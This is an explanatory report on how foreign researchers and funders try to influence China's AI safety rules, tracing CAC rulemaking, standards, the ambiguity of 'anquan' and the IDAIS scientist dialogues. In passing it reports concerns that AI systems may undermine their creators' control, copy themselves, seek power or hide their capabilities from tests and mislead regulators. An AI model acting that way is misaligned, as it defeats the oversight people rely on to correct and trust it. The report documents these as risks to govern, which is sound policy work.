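# Can Outsiders Influence AI Safety Governance in China?

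## What does it mean to influence Chinese AI safety governance from outside?

AI safety governance consists of the laws, standards and company rules that governments and developers use to try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In China, as elsewhere, most of it deals with everyday harms such as fraud, leaked data and forbidden content. A smaller part deals with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system.

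For some years, foundations, researchers and advocates in Western countries have tried to enlarge that smaller part. They meet Chinese scientists, translate books and papers, and support organisations inside China such as Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Much of the writing on the subject addresses whether Chinese positions on catastrophic risk have changed but assumes that outsiders caused the change, which is a separate question.

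### Who tries to reach whom

Outsiders can try to influence two groups, developers and regulators. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career review from the British non-profit 80,000 Hours, names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Tencent, Huawei and Z.ai among the developers where safety researchers might work. These companies decide what to test before releasing a model and whether to release it.

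On the government side, the central body is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which guided the drafting of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre assembled AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text, a technical document of the standards committee TC260. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, also stresses that regulators, academics and companies produced the framework together. The two targets therefore overlap, and a foreign scientist who persuades a researcher at a Chinese laboratory may also be indirectly reaching someone who drafts official documents.

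The outsiders include foundations, which pay for meetings, research posts and training, and research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, which study Chinese policy and sometimes host talks. Individual scientists also have influence of their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, held a public dialogue with Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, at the academy's 2021 conference. Advocacy groups press for international agreements. "Outside" refers to where the money or initiative comes from rather than the nationality of the people doing the work, many of whom are Chinese.

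### Why they try

The case for trying starts with how close Chinese developers are to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag may be greater, because American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

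The gap was wider in older measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In the spring of 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. These tests differ from Raschka's index, so the fall in the gap from eight months to three is only weak evidence that China is catching up.

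American models have a longer lead in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that a joint British and American study in July 2026 gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The general gap could also grow again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown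 on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

Even a nine-month lead is short. If a dangerous ability appears in an American model, a Chinese model will probably have it within about a year, so safety rules that bind only Western companies would give the world only that much extra time.

The point is stronger because most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for free. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains why this makes commercial sense. Moonshot had so little spare computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Alibaba's Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models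 and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). On OpenRouter, a service through which developers switch between models, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) in one week of October 2026, and American models processed 18.97 trillion (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). The Zhang and Chu articles come from Chinese state media, and OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from an American company, so the numbers show that Chinese models are widely used but not that they dominate.

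Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, and users can train away its safeguards. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The last chance to prevent such use is the developer's decision before release, and Chinese companies make that decision for many of the world's most popular open models.

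The same closeness can support the opposite policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest that will "shape the global balance of power for decades". China hawks, who favour a hard line towards Beijing and distrust cooperation with it, would rather slow China down than advise it.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, distinguishes AI safety, which is about human control over AI, from AI security, which is about matters such as content and cyberattacks. The "AI Safety Governance Framework" comes from a committee whose name Geopolitechs translates as the "National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee". Both "Safety" in the framework's title and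 "Security" in the committee's name are translations of *anquan*.

A Western reader who hears that Chinese companies have made AI safety commitments and helped write safety standards may not realise that much of the content is censorship rather than tests for bioweapons or loss of control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample safety questions that a key body in drafting a national standard had helped write. The questions test whether a model recognises that advocacy of human rights can threaten state power, and that negative foreign opinion of China can be a risk to national security. Ten of the 17 companies that signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standards. *AI Safety in China #21*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, was milder about China's first national standards on AI security but noted that they address current harms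 and not emerging frontier risks.

A Chinese official who hears a foreigner call for more AI safety may also take it as a remark about national security, and may agree or object for reasons the speaker never had in mind. But the breadth of *anquan* also helps advocates. As 80,000 Hours points out, Framework 2.0, an *anquan* document, also covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so advocates can raise catastrophic risk under a heading that the state already takes seriously.

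### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials talk to officials and can commit their governments. China and the United Kingdom held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025. In the summer of 2026, the newsletter Pekingnology noted reports that China and the United States were preparing for talks in mid-September, their first dedicated to AI safety since Donald Trump returned to office.

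Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as scientists, think-tank researchers and retired officials. Nobody there can promise anything on a government's behalf, so participants can speak more freely, but it is also hard to tell afterwards whether the talks mattered. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts. A foundation can pay for Track 2 talks and often for Track 1.5. It cannot convene official Track 1 talks, and can only hope that what people say in the unofficial talks reaches them.

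### A ladder of outcomes

Claims of success in this field range from "the scientists had a good conversation" to "China changed its rules". It helps to rank them on a five-level scale.

1. Awareness: Chinese scientists, executives or officials know about catastrophic AI risks and take them seriously. A researcher named Fu told Sixth Tone that awareness of AI safety among Chinese AI researchers had risen "noticeably" within a year.
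2. Public statements: people or companies put their names to a position, as the participants in a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai did when they agreed that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control.
3. Official texts: a law, standard, plan or framework includes the concern. The passages on loss of control in Framework 2.0 are on this rung.
4. Company practice: developers test for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, and delay or restrict a model because of it.
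5. Enforcement: regulators check what companies do about catastrophic risk and penalise those that fall short.

Evidence is plentiful for the lower rungs of the ladder and scarce for the higher ones, which do more to reduce actual danger. Reaching one rung does not automatically lead to the next. Fu also told Sixth Tone that safety research in China still depends largely on people's own motivation and spare time and does not necessarily advance a career, so awareness exists without the incentives that would turn it into practice. The upper rungs are easy to misjudge because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." Since 2023 Chinese rules have required security assessments and algorithm filings from generative AI companies, so the means of enforcement exist, but penalizing a company for political content does not count as progress on AI safety.

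### What a grant can buy

Tractability and counterfactual effect help distinguish worthwhile efforts from mere activity. Tractability is the expected progress on a problem from an additional unit of money or work. The counterfactual effect of an effort is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, a workshop that precedes a new Chinese standard has no counterfactual effect on that standard if the drafters would have written the same text anyway.

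A funder can put these ideas, together with the risk of doing damage, into a simple formula for the expected value of a grant:

Expected value = (p × V) − (q × H)

Here p is the chance that the grant changes an outcome, V is the value of that change, q is the chance that the grant does harm, and H is the size of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foundation considers spending $500,000 on a series of workshops. It estimates a 2% chance that the workshops will lead to a testing rule it values at $100 million, and a 1% chance that they will cause a backlash it would count as a $60 million loss. The expected value is $2 million minus $0.6 million, or $1.4 million, well above the cost.

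Now suppose that Chinese regulators would have adopted the rule anyway in three out of four of the cases where it follows the workshops. The true p is then 0.5%, the first term shrinks to $0.5 million, and the expected value is minus $0.1 million before counting the foundation's costs. The two versions differ only in what regulators would have done without the workshops, which is the quantity outsiders find hardest to observe.

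The second half of the formula matters as much as the first. A large foreign grant could lead Chinese officials to see AI safety as a foreign influence operation and shut down the local field. A safety researcher who joins a Chinese developer might only speed up the technology and worsen the race, as 80,000 Hours warns. The review also cautions against acting alone where one person's mistake can harm everyone else.

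### How much one person can expect to achieve

The 80,000 Hours review is the best-known attempt to judge this work as a career. Based on what it calls a shallow investigation, it recommends the path to people with an especially good personal fit. Its main argument is that few people do this work. The review guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, and that less than a tenth of them are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. It concludes that "only around 100 people" were doing so as of 2021.

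That number is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. It rests on a count from October 2021, when three of 60 staff members at two organisations worked on China-related topics. That is 5%, which would give 50 people at most, so the reasoning in the review supports "fewer than 100" better than "around 100". Other parts of the page have since been updated and mention many new Chinese institutions, but the estimate still dates from before ChatGPT. Although it is good evidence that the field was tiny in 2021, it is a poor guide to the field's size now.

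According to the review, a person's work will have much impact only if four conditions hold. They must be in the right place when key decisions are made, and they must have the judgement and expertise to improve those decisions. Advanced AI must carry large enough dangers or benefits for the work to matter. And the coordination problem must be solvable but not solved by default. The review considers it somewhat unlikely that all four conditions hold at once, so it expects the median person to have little impact. If each condition had an even chance (another invented figure) and they were independent, all four would hold about 6% of the time. The review still recommends the career because the impact could be very large when they do. In the formula above, a large enough V can likewise make the work worthwhile even when p is small.

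The last of the four conditions weakens the review's own case for tractability. The review calls the problem "somewhat tractable", citing China's 2023 rules on generative AI, Framework 2.0 and the growth of Chinese safety research, while acknowledging high uncertainty. These developments do show that Chinese institutions can change. But if the institutions changed for their own reasons, the same developments are evidence that part of the problem is being solved without outsiders, and that an additional outsider would change less than the trend implies.

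## How are AI safety rules made in China, and where can outside ideas enter?

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traced the clauses of China's AI regulations back to the people who first proposed them. He concluded that Xi Jinping sets the general direction and that no official will contradict Xi's stated wishes, but that scholars, journalists, companies and mid-level officials supply most of the content. Many foreign observers assume instead that Xi personally decides AI policy, which would leave a foreign scientist or funder almost no way to affect it.

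### From a concern to a regulation

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the arrival of a new app. Party ideology and Xi's priorities then determine whether the change counts as a problem and which solutions are acceptable. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies debate what to do in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, ministries write the rules. The order is loose, and a proposal may move between layers several times.

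Concerns that shape China's AI rules can start outside government. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of delivery drivers who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by the apps' algorithms. The article relied on the work of Chinese sociologists, who had built on American research. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the internet regulator had put protections for such workers into its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, advisers who worked on the draft said that the article was the reason, which is unusually direct evidence of influence.

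Research institutes close to the state turn such concerns into proposals. The most influential is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It holds workshops with companies and universities, drafts tests, and certifies products that pass them. The certificates don't give companies full legal protection, but they indicate where regulation is heading.

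The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does most of the drafting. Its officials know a lot about controlling online content but less about AI, so they rely on outside experts. They may consult more than a hundred people on one regulation, and they ask some of them to write parts of it. The choice of experts depends partly on whom the head of the drafting bureau already knows. The bureau sends its draft to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries, publishes it for comment, revises it, and sends it to the ministries again. Ministries that sign the final version sometimes add their own clauses. For example, a ban on using recommendation algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared only after the market regulator joined as a signatory, and Sheehan thinks the regulator probably asked for it.

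### What each body can decide

| Body | What it decides | Part in AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Party Central Committee and Politburo | Priorities for the whole system | Put deepfakes and recommendation algorithms on the agenda in 2020 |
| National People's Congress (legislature) | National laws | Has passed no AI law |
| State Council (cabinet) | Administrative regulations, and which draft laws go to the legislature | Announced work on an AI law in 2023 |
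| Cyberspace Administration | Binding rules for online services, and whether to accept a company's registration | Drafted the rules of 2021, 2022 and 2023 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and standards | Co-signed the 2021 and 2022 rules |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and ethics guidance | Did not sign the 2021 and 2022 rules |
| Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator | Policing, competition and market standards | Both co-signed the 2021 rules; the security ministry also signed those of 2022 |
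| TC260 | Technical standards | Wrote the guidance for companies' safety self-assessments |
| CAICT | Nothing binding | Advises, tests and certifies |

The CAC took the lead because the first AI rules dealt with online content, its speciality. Sheehan left open whether the CAC would keep that lead as regulators turned to other uses of AI, and other agencies have since taken a larger part. In May 2026 the CAC co-wrote guidelines on AI agents with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner (Caixin, *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development*, 2026). The commission also promotes the industry. In 2025 it promised to help private companies produce more "dark horses", probably meaning start-ups like DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders who have learned how the CAC works may therefore find that agencies with stronger reasons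 to favour growth also decide the rules on frontier AI.

### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

The rules on deep synthesis, China's official term for AI-generated images, sound, video and text, are Sheehan's best example of foreign ideas entering the process and domestic interests reshaping them. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone on the American website Reddit who, in late 2017, put the faces of female celebrities onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Chinese state media first covered deepfakes in August 2018, in an article about an American military research project to detect them.

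Deepfakes became an issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip went viral, and within two days the user had removed it and apologised. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited work from the United States. *Beijing Youth Daily* cited a Carnegie Endowment video on how countries should tackle deepfakes, and other Chinese articles cited research at New York University and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed helped make.

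Officials moved quickly. In April 2019 a subcommittee of the legislature announced an amendment to the civil code that banned using "information technology fabrication" to violate people's rights to their own likeness. Meanwhile, the CAC had an industry alliance led by CAICT set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to add any recommendations. After a face-swapping app called Zao caused another outcry, the CAC and two other agencies issued vaguely worded rules in November 2019 that banned fake news made with deep learning and required labels on fabricated video and audio.

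In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee named deepfakes in its five-year outline for legislation. Sheehan credits the CAC, a government agency, with getting them included and calls this policy entrepreneurship. The term means promoting an idea inside a political system and waiting until those in power will adopt it.

By then Tencent had also become involved. It owns a streaming service, a film studio and many online games, so it stood to gain from AI-generated content and lose from strict rules. In a May 2020 report, its research institute rejected "deepfake" as an "amateur and unscientific" label for the whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute also reviewed American and European bills, accepted that some regulation might be necessary, and advised governments not to rush. State media had never used the new term before the report. The CAC then used "deep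 synthesis" in the title of its January 2022 draft and did not use "deepfake" anywhere in the text.

Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the term or the drafters picked it up on their own. The report may also have partly backfired. Regulators had been worried mainly about face swaps, but Tencent had listed many other uses of the technology, and the CAC's definition covered them too, including generated text. The final rules, which the CAC signed with the industry and public security ministries on 25 November 2022, require providers to follow "the correct political direction", put a digital watermark in all generated content, and add a visible label where the content might mislead people.

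American work helped Chinese writers understand deepfakes, and Tencent used foreign bills in its own argument. But a Chinese scandal and the Party's long-standing worry about online content made the state act, and a Chinese company probably gave the rules their name and possibly their breadth. The American work therefore probably had little effect on whether China regulated deepfakes. None of the Americans the newspapers cited appears to have been trying to influence Chinese policy.

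It is harder to judge how much foreign ideas contributed to the algorithm registry, the database in which companies must describe algorithms that could sway public opinion. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that its agencies use. But Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, had called for a registry in 2016, and the Chinese state already kept registers of everything from books to building projects. If the Chinese drafters did borrow the form of New York's directory, they used it for a different purpose. New York's directory tells citizens about algorithms their government uses, while China's registry gives the state information about algorithms that companies use.

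### The generative AI rules of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the ministries signed the deep synthesis rules. Those rules already covered generated text, but the CAC judged them inadequate and in April 2023 published a draft regulation on generative AI. The draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that chatbots, which often invent facts, might never meet. Chinese scholars, companies and officials then debated in public how to control content without seriously harming a young industry.

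The final rules, which DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes as significantly revised, took effect on 15 August. They were much less restrictive and gave equal weight to development and safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) connects the change to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Providers still had to assess the safety of their services, but mainly to prevent politically sensitive output.

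Officials also changed how the registry worked without changing its legal basis. At first, companies only had to file some information. In 2023 regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made filing more like applying for a licence. That October, a standards body proposed specific tests. Less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

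The same system could be used to control catastrophic risks. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, pointed out that regulators who became worried about biological weapons could add the subject to the self-assessment that companies already complete. In a February 2024 technical document on the self-assessments, TC260 advised providers to watch for deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons. But it set no concrete tests for them, and the first draft of a national standard based on the document, released in May, did not specify these risks. TC260 has since addressed such risks again in its non-binding safety governance frameworks.

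### Which documents have force

Laws, State Council regulations and rules signed by ministries are binding, and regulators can punish companies that break them. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, largely because of the requirement to label AI-generated content. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) lists Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps the CAC penalised. The labelling requirement goes back to the concern about deepfakes, which took about seven years to get from newspaper articles to enforcement. These penalties don't show that regulators police catastrophic risk.

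There are far more standards, with nearly 200 key ones for AI by August 2026, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Many are formally voluntary, but a standard can become compulsory in practice if regulators use it to decide whether to accept a registration. Foreign readers may therefore underestimate a Chinese safety standard because it is voluntary. They may also overestimate what the standards cover if they assume that every danger a standards body mentions has a corresponding test.

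Companies' voluntary commitments have no legal force, although similar requirements sometimes become law later. In 2019 and 2020 the CAICT-led committee drafted a pledge for companies to respect users' right to choose. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms gave users a legal right to switch the recommendations off. Companies' more recent pledges on frontier AI safety are also voluntary, and regulators have no duty to follow up on them.

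Leaders' speeches and Party decisions direct officials, and they don't constrain companies until a ministry turns them into requirements. Xi's 2018 statement that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable did not require developers to change their products, but it gave officials a goal to write rules towards. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting where Party leaders set out economic and social plans, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Ng noted that the official study guide to the decision, which Xi helped to edit, placed AI safety beside biosecurity and natural disasters. The guide also referred favourably to the European Union's AI legislation and the international AI safety summits. So people near the top of the system had read foreign work on AI safety and found it respectable enough to cite.

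### No national AI law yet

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law, and Sheehan thought a text might appear by 2024. The State Council's 2024 plan listed a draft for submission to the legislature that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). Scholars also wrote their own model versions. Ng described two, one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both contained provisions on frontier safety, special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, and exemptions for open-source AI.

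No official AI law has followed. Changhao observed in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that the legislature's committee reports for 2025 gave no meaningful update on one. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Two months later the State Council went further and promised, in the preface to its annual legislative plan, to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But the plan lists 14 draft laws for submission and 28 more in preparation, and none of them is an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The laws that the legislature's Standing Committee passed on 6 November, listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against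 cross-border corruption* (2026), did not include one either.

China's delay in passing a comprehensive AI law looks deliberate. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two prominent legal scholars defended regulating particular uses first and passing a comprehensive law once conditions are right. They wanted lawmakers to focus for now on removing barriers to AI development and filling gaps in areas such as data and liability. They suggested that China could move the rules on registration and security assessment into higher-level law over the next three to five years.

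More safety rules may come sooner through standards than through the law. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports from November, says that China's economic planner intends to set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. The digest includes neither the text of the standards nor a date for them. If the reports are right, an outsider interested in loss of control has more reason to follow the standards than to wait for the law.

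### How advisers reach the leadership

Academics are among the main people who bring policy ideas to China's leaders, and many advise senior officials directly. University presidents are generally Party officials, so universities are not independent of the Party, but officials can therefore treat a professor's advice as coming from inside the system. Tsinghua University in Beijing stands out because it is China's leading university for science and engineering, has had close ties to foreign universities since its founding, and employs several of the country's best-known voices on AI risk.

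Singer and colleagues describe three of them. Xue Lan is an important external adviser to the State Council and runs an institute at Tsinghua that studies AI governance in China and abroad. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Xi has praised him in a public letter, and he is one of the main conveners of the IDAIS meetings. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre that has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks. All three helped build CnAISDA, the network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

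This kind of access does not guarantee a binding rule. Xue chaired the committee under the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms said that humans must always keep control of AI, but they were only guidance, and the science ministry did not co-sign the binding regulations of that year or the next. So concern about loss of control entered official documents through a ministry that had little part in the rules companies had to obey.

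The most direct route to the top is a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders who head the Party. An expert lectures on a subject, and Xi then gives a speech that officials treat as guidance. A foreign scientist cannot ask for a place on the programme, and can only hope that the lecturer has read the relevant papers. Ideas can also change meaning once they arrive. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, notes that artificial general intelligence came up briefly at a Politburo study session in 2023. It did not appear in a major national policy document again until the five-year plan of 2026, where the leadership presented it as something to explore and develop. The same plan made the spread of AI through the economy a top national priority, with a target of 90% by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year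 plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). An adviser proposing a safety rule has to show that it is compatible with that target.

### Where an outsider can and cannot enter

Outsiders have the most room to influence rules before officials start drafting them. Chinese journalists and scholars read foreign research when a new problem appears, so clear published work on a risk may reach them even if the researchers know nobody in China. The American material on deepfakes, for example, was useful because it already existed when the face-swapping scandal broke.

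During drafting, foreign ideas enter mostly through the Chinese experts whom officials consult. Since a bureau chief may rely on existing contacts, a foreign researcher needs to know those experts before the consultation begins. Once the CAC publishes a draft for comment, outsiders can at least see the wording and send suggested changes to Chinese colleagues. A draft can change a great deal at this stage, as the 2023 rules did, though those changes suited Chinese industry and the leadership's economic aims.

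Technical standards may be the most promising place for work on catastrophic risk. A test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen is useful to a Chinese standards committee whatever its members think of American foreign policy, and it could be added to a self-assessment that companies already have to do. International standards bodies offer a more formal route. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China worked with several other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China's economic planner offered to work with foreign partners on standards and AI safety governance. Local governments are another possibility, because China often tries out policies locally before adopting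 them nationally. Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on large models or general AI, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. These policies aimed mainly to promote the industry, but they also had provisions on safety testing and international cooperation.

Foreigners do not take part in the later, more powerful stages of rulemaking. Ministries bargain over a draft in private, and the drafting groups do not always reveal their members. The State Council chooses which bills to send to the legislature, and the Party leadership sets the priorities that all of them follow. Political control of content is not negotiable, so a proposal that would weaken it will fail even if it would improve safety.

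Organised public pressure is not an option even for Chinese citizens. Regulators responded to the magazine article about delivery drivers, but police often detained the leaders of the drivers' strikes. Police arrested a prominent labour organiser early in 2021, and that August the CAC published the draft rules that promised delivery workers better protection.

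## What do dialogues between scientists do?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meant to influence Chinese policy through the kind of expert officials already consult. Senior AI scientists from China, North America and Europe have held five of these Track 2 meetings since October 2023 and published a joint statement after each. The meetings usually last two to four days.

### Who convenes, hosts and pays

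Four scientists convene the series. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are at Tsinghua, where Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded the Institute for AI Industry Research. Stuart Russell is at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner like Yao, is at the Université de Montréal.

American non-profits do most of the practical work of organising the dialogues. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ran the first meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, a British host of private discussions (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the others. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and is now independent, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board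 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Forum also does research, runs workshops and advises other non-profits.

American foundations pay for much of this. Good Ventures lists two grants to the Forum, totalling $1,167,513, which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended for its work on AI policy. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Together the grants come to about $1.6 million, a small sum for an effort to influence a major power's policy.

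The lists of signatories show whom the organisers want to attend. IDAIS records for the first three meetings show a core group that comes back each time. The other signatories are heads of research institutes, governance scholars, a few people from companies and some junior researchers. The Chinese members of the core group include Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, who both signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

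In Beijing the participants compared research agendas and possible regulations on the first day, agreed on a statement, and presented it to officials and executives on the second. The Venice meeting also produced its text first, and policy experts and former heads of state then joined to discuss it (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)). Thirty people are unlikely to write a thousand words of policy from scratch in a day or two, so the organisers probably bring a draft, which would give them considerable influence over what the scientists agree on.

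### The five meetings

The numbers below come from the lists that IDAIS has published, sorted by where each signatory worked.

| Meeting | Partners | Signatories | Based in China | Reported meeting with Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation, Russell's centre | 19 | 4 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | 24 | 13 | Yes |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 31 | 11 | None |
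| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 | Yes |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four conveners and others | At least 2 | None |

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's centre. The signatories wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to register every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to make frontier developers accept independent audits. They also wanted red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, though nobody could shut down every copy of a model whose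 weights are public. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, sets out five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", take actions that unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. Without it, the others would be hard to enforce, because tests are of little use on a model that can hide its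 capabilities.

The signatories said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. They also proposed that a country have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met global standards. They kept the demand that developers and government funders put a third of their research spending into safety.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, were among the new signatories. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), published by FAR.AI, says the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.ai, but none of the officials. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as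 attending. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a trip 16 months later as apparently Hinton's first visit to China, so he may have taken part remotely or only signed.

In Venice the participants worked on how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. National safety authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies, and an international body would bring these authorities together. Developers would have to submit a safety case (a quantitative argument that a system is safe) before releasing any model above a set capability level. New funds would pay for ways to check whether a developer or a foreign government was telling the truth about safety. The scientists also asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their competition over AI capabilities.

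The policymakers in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed the statement. The organisers reported no meeting with serving Chinese officials. Futurism, a technology news site, found the statement detailed about remedies but relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise.

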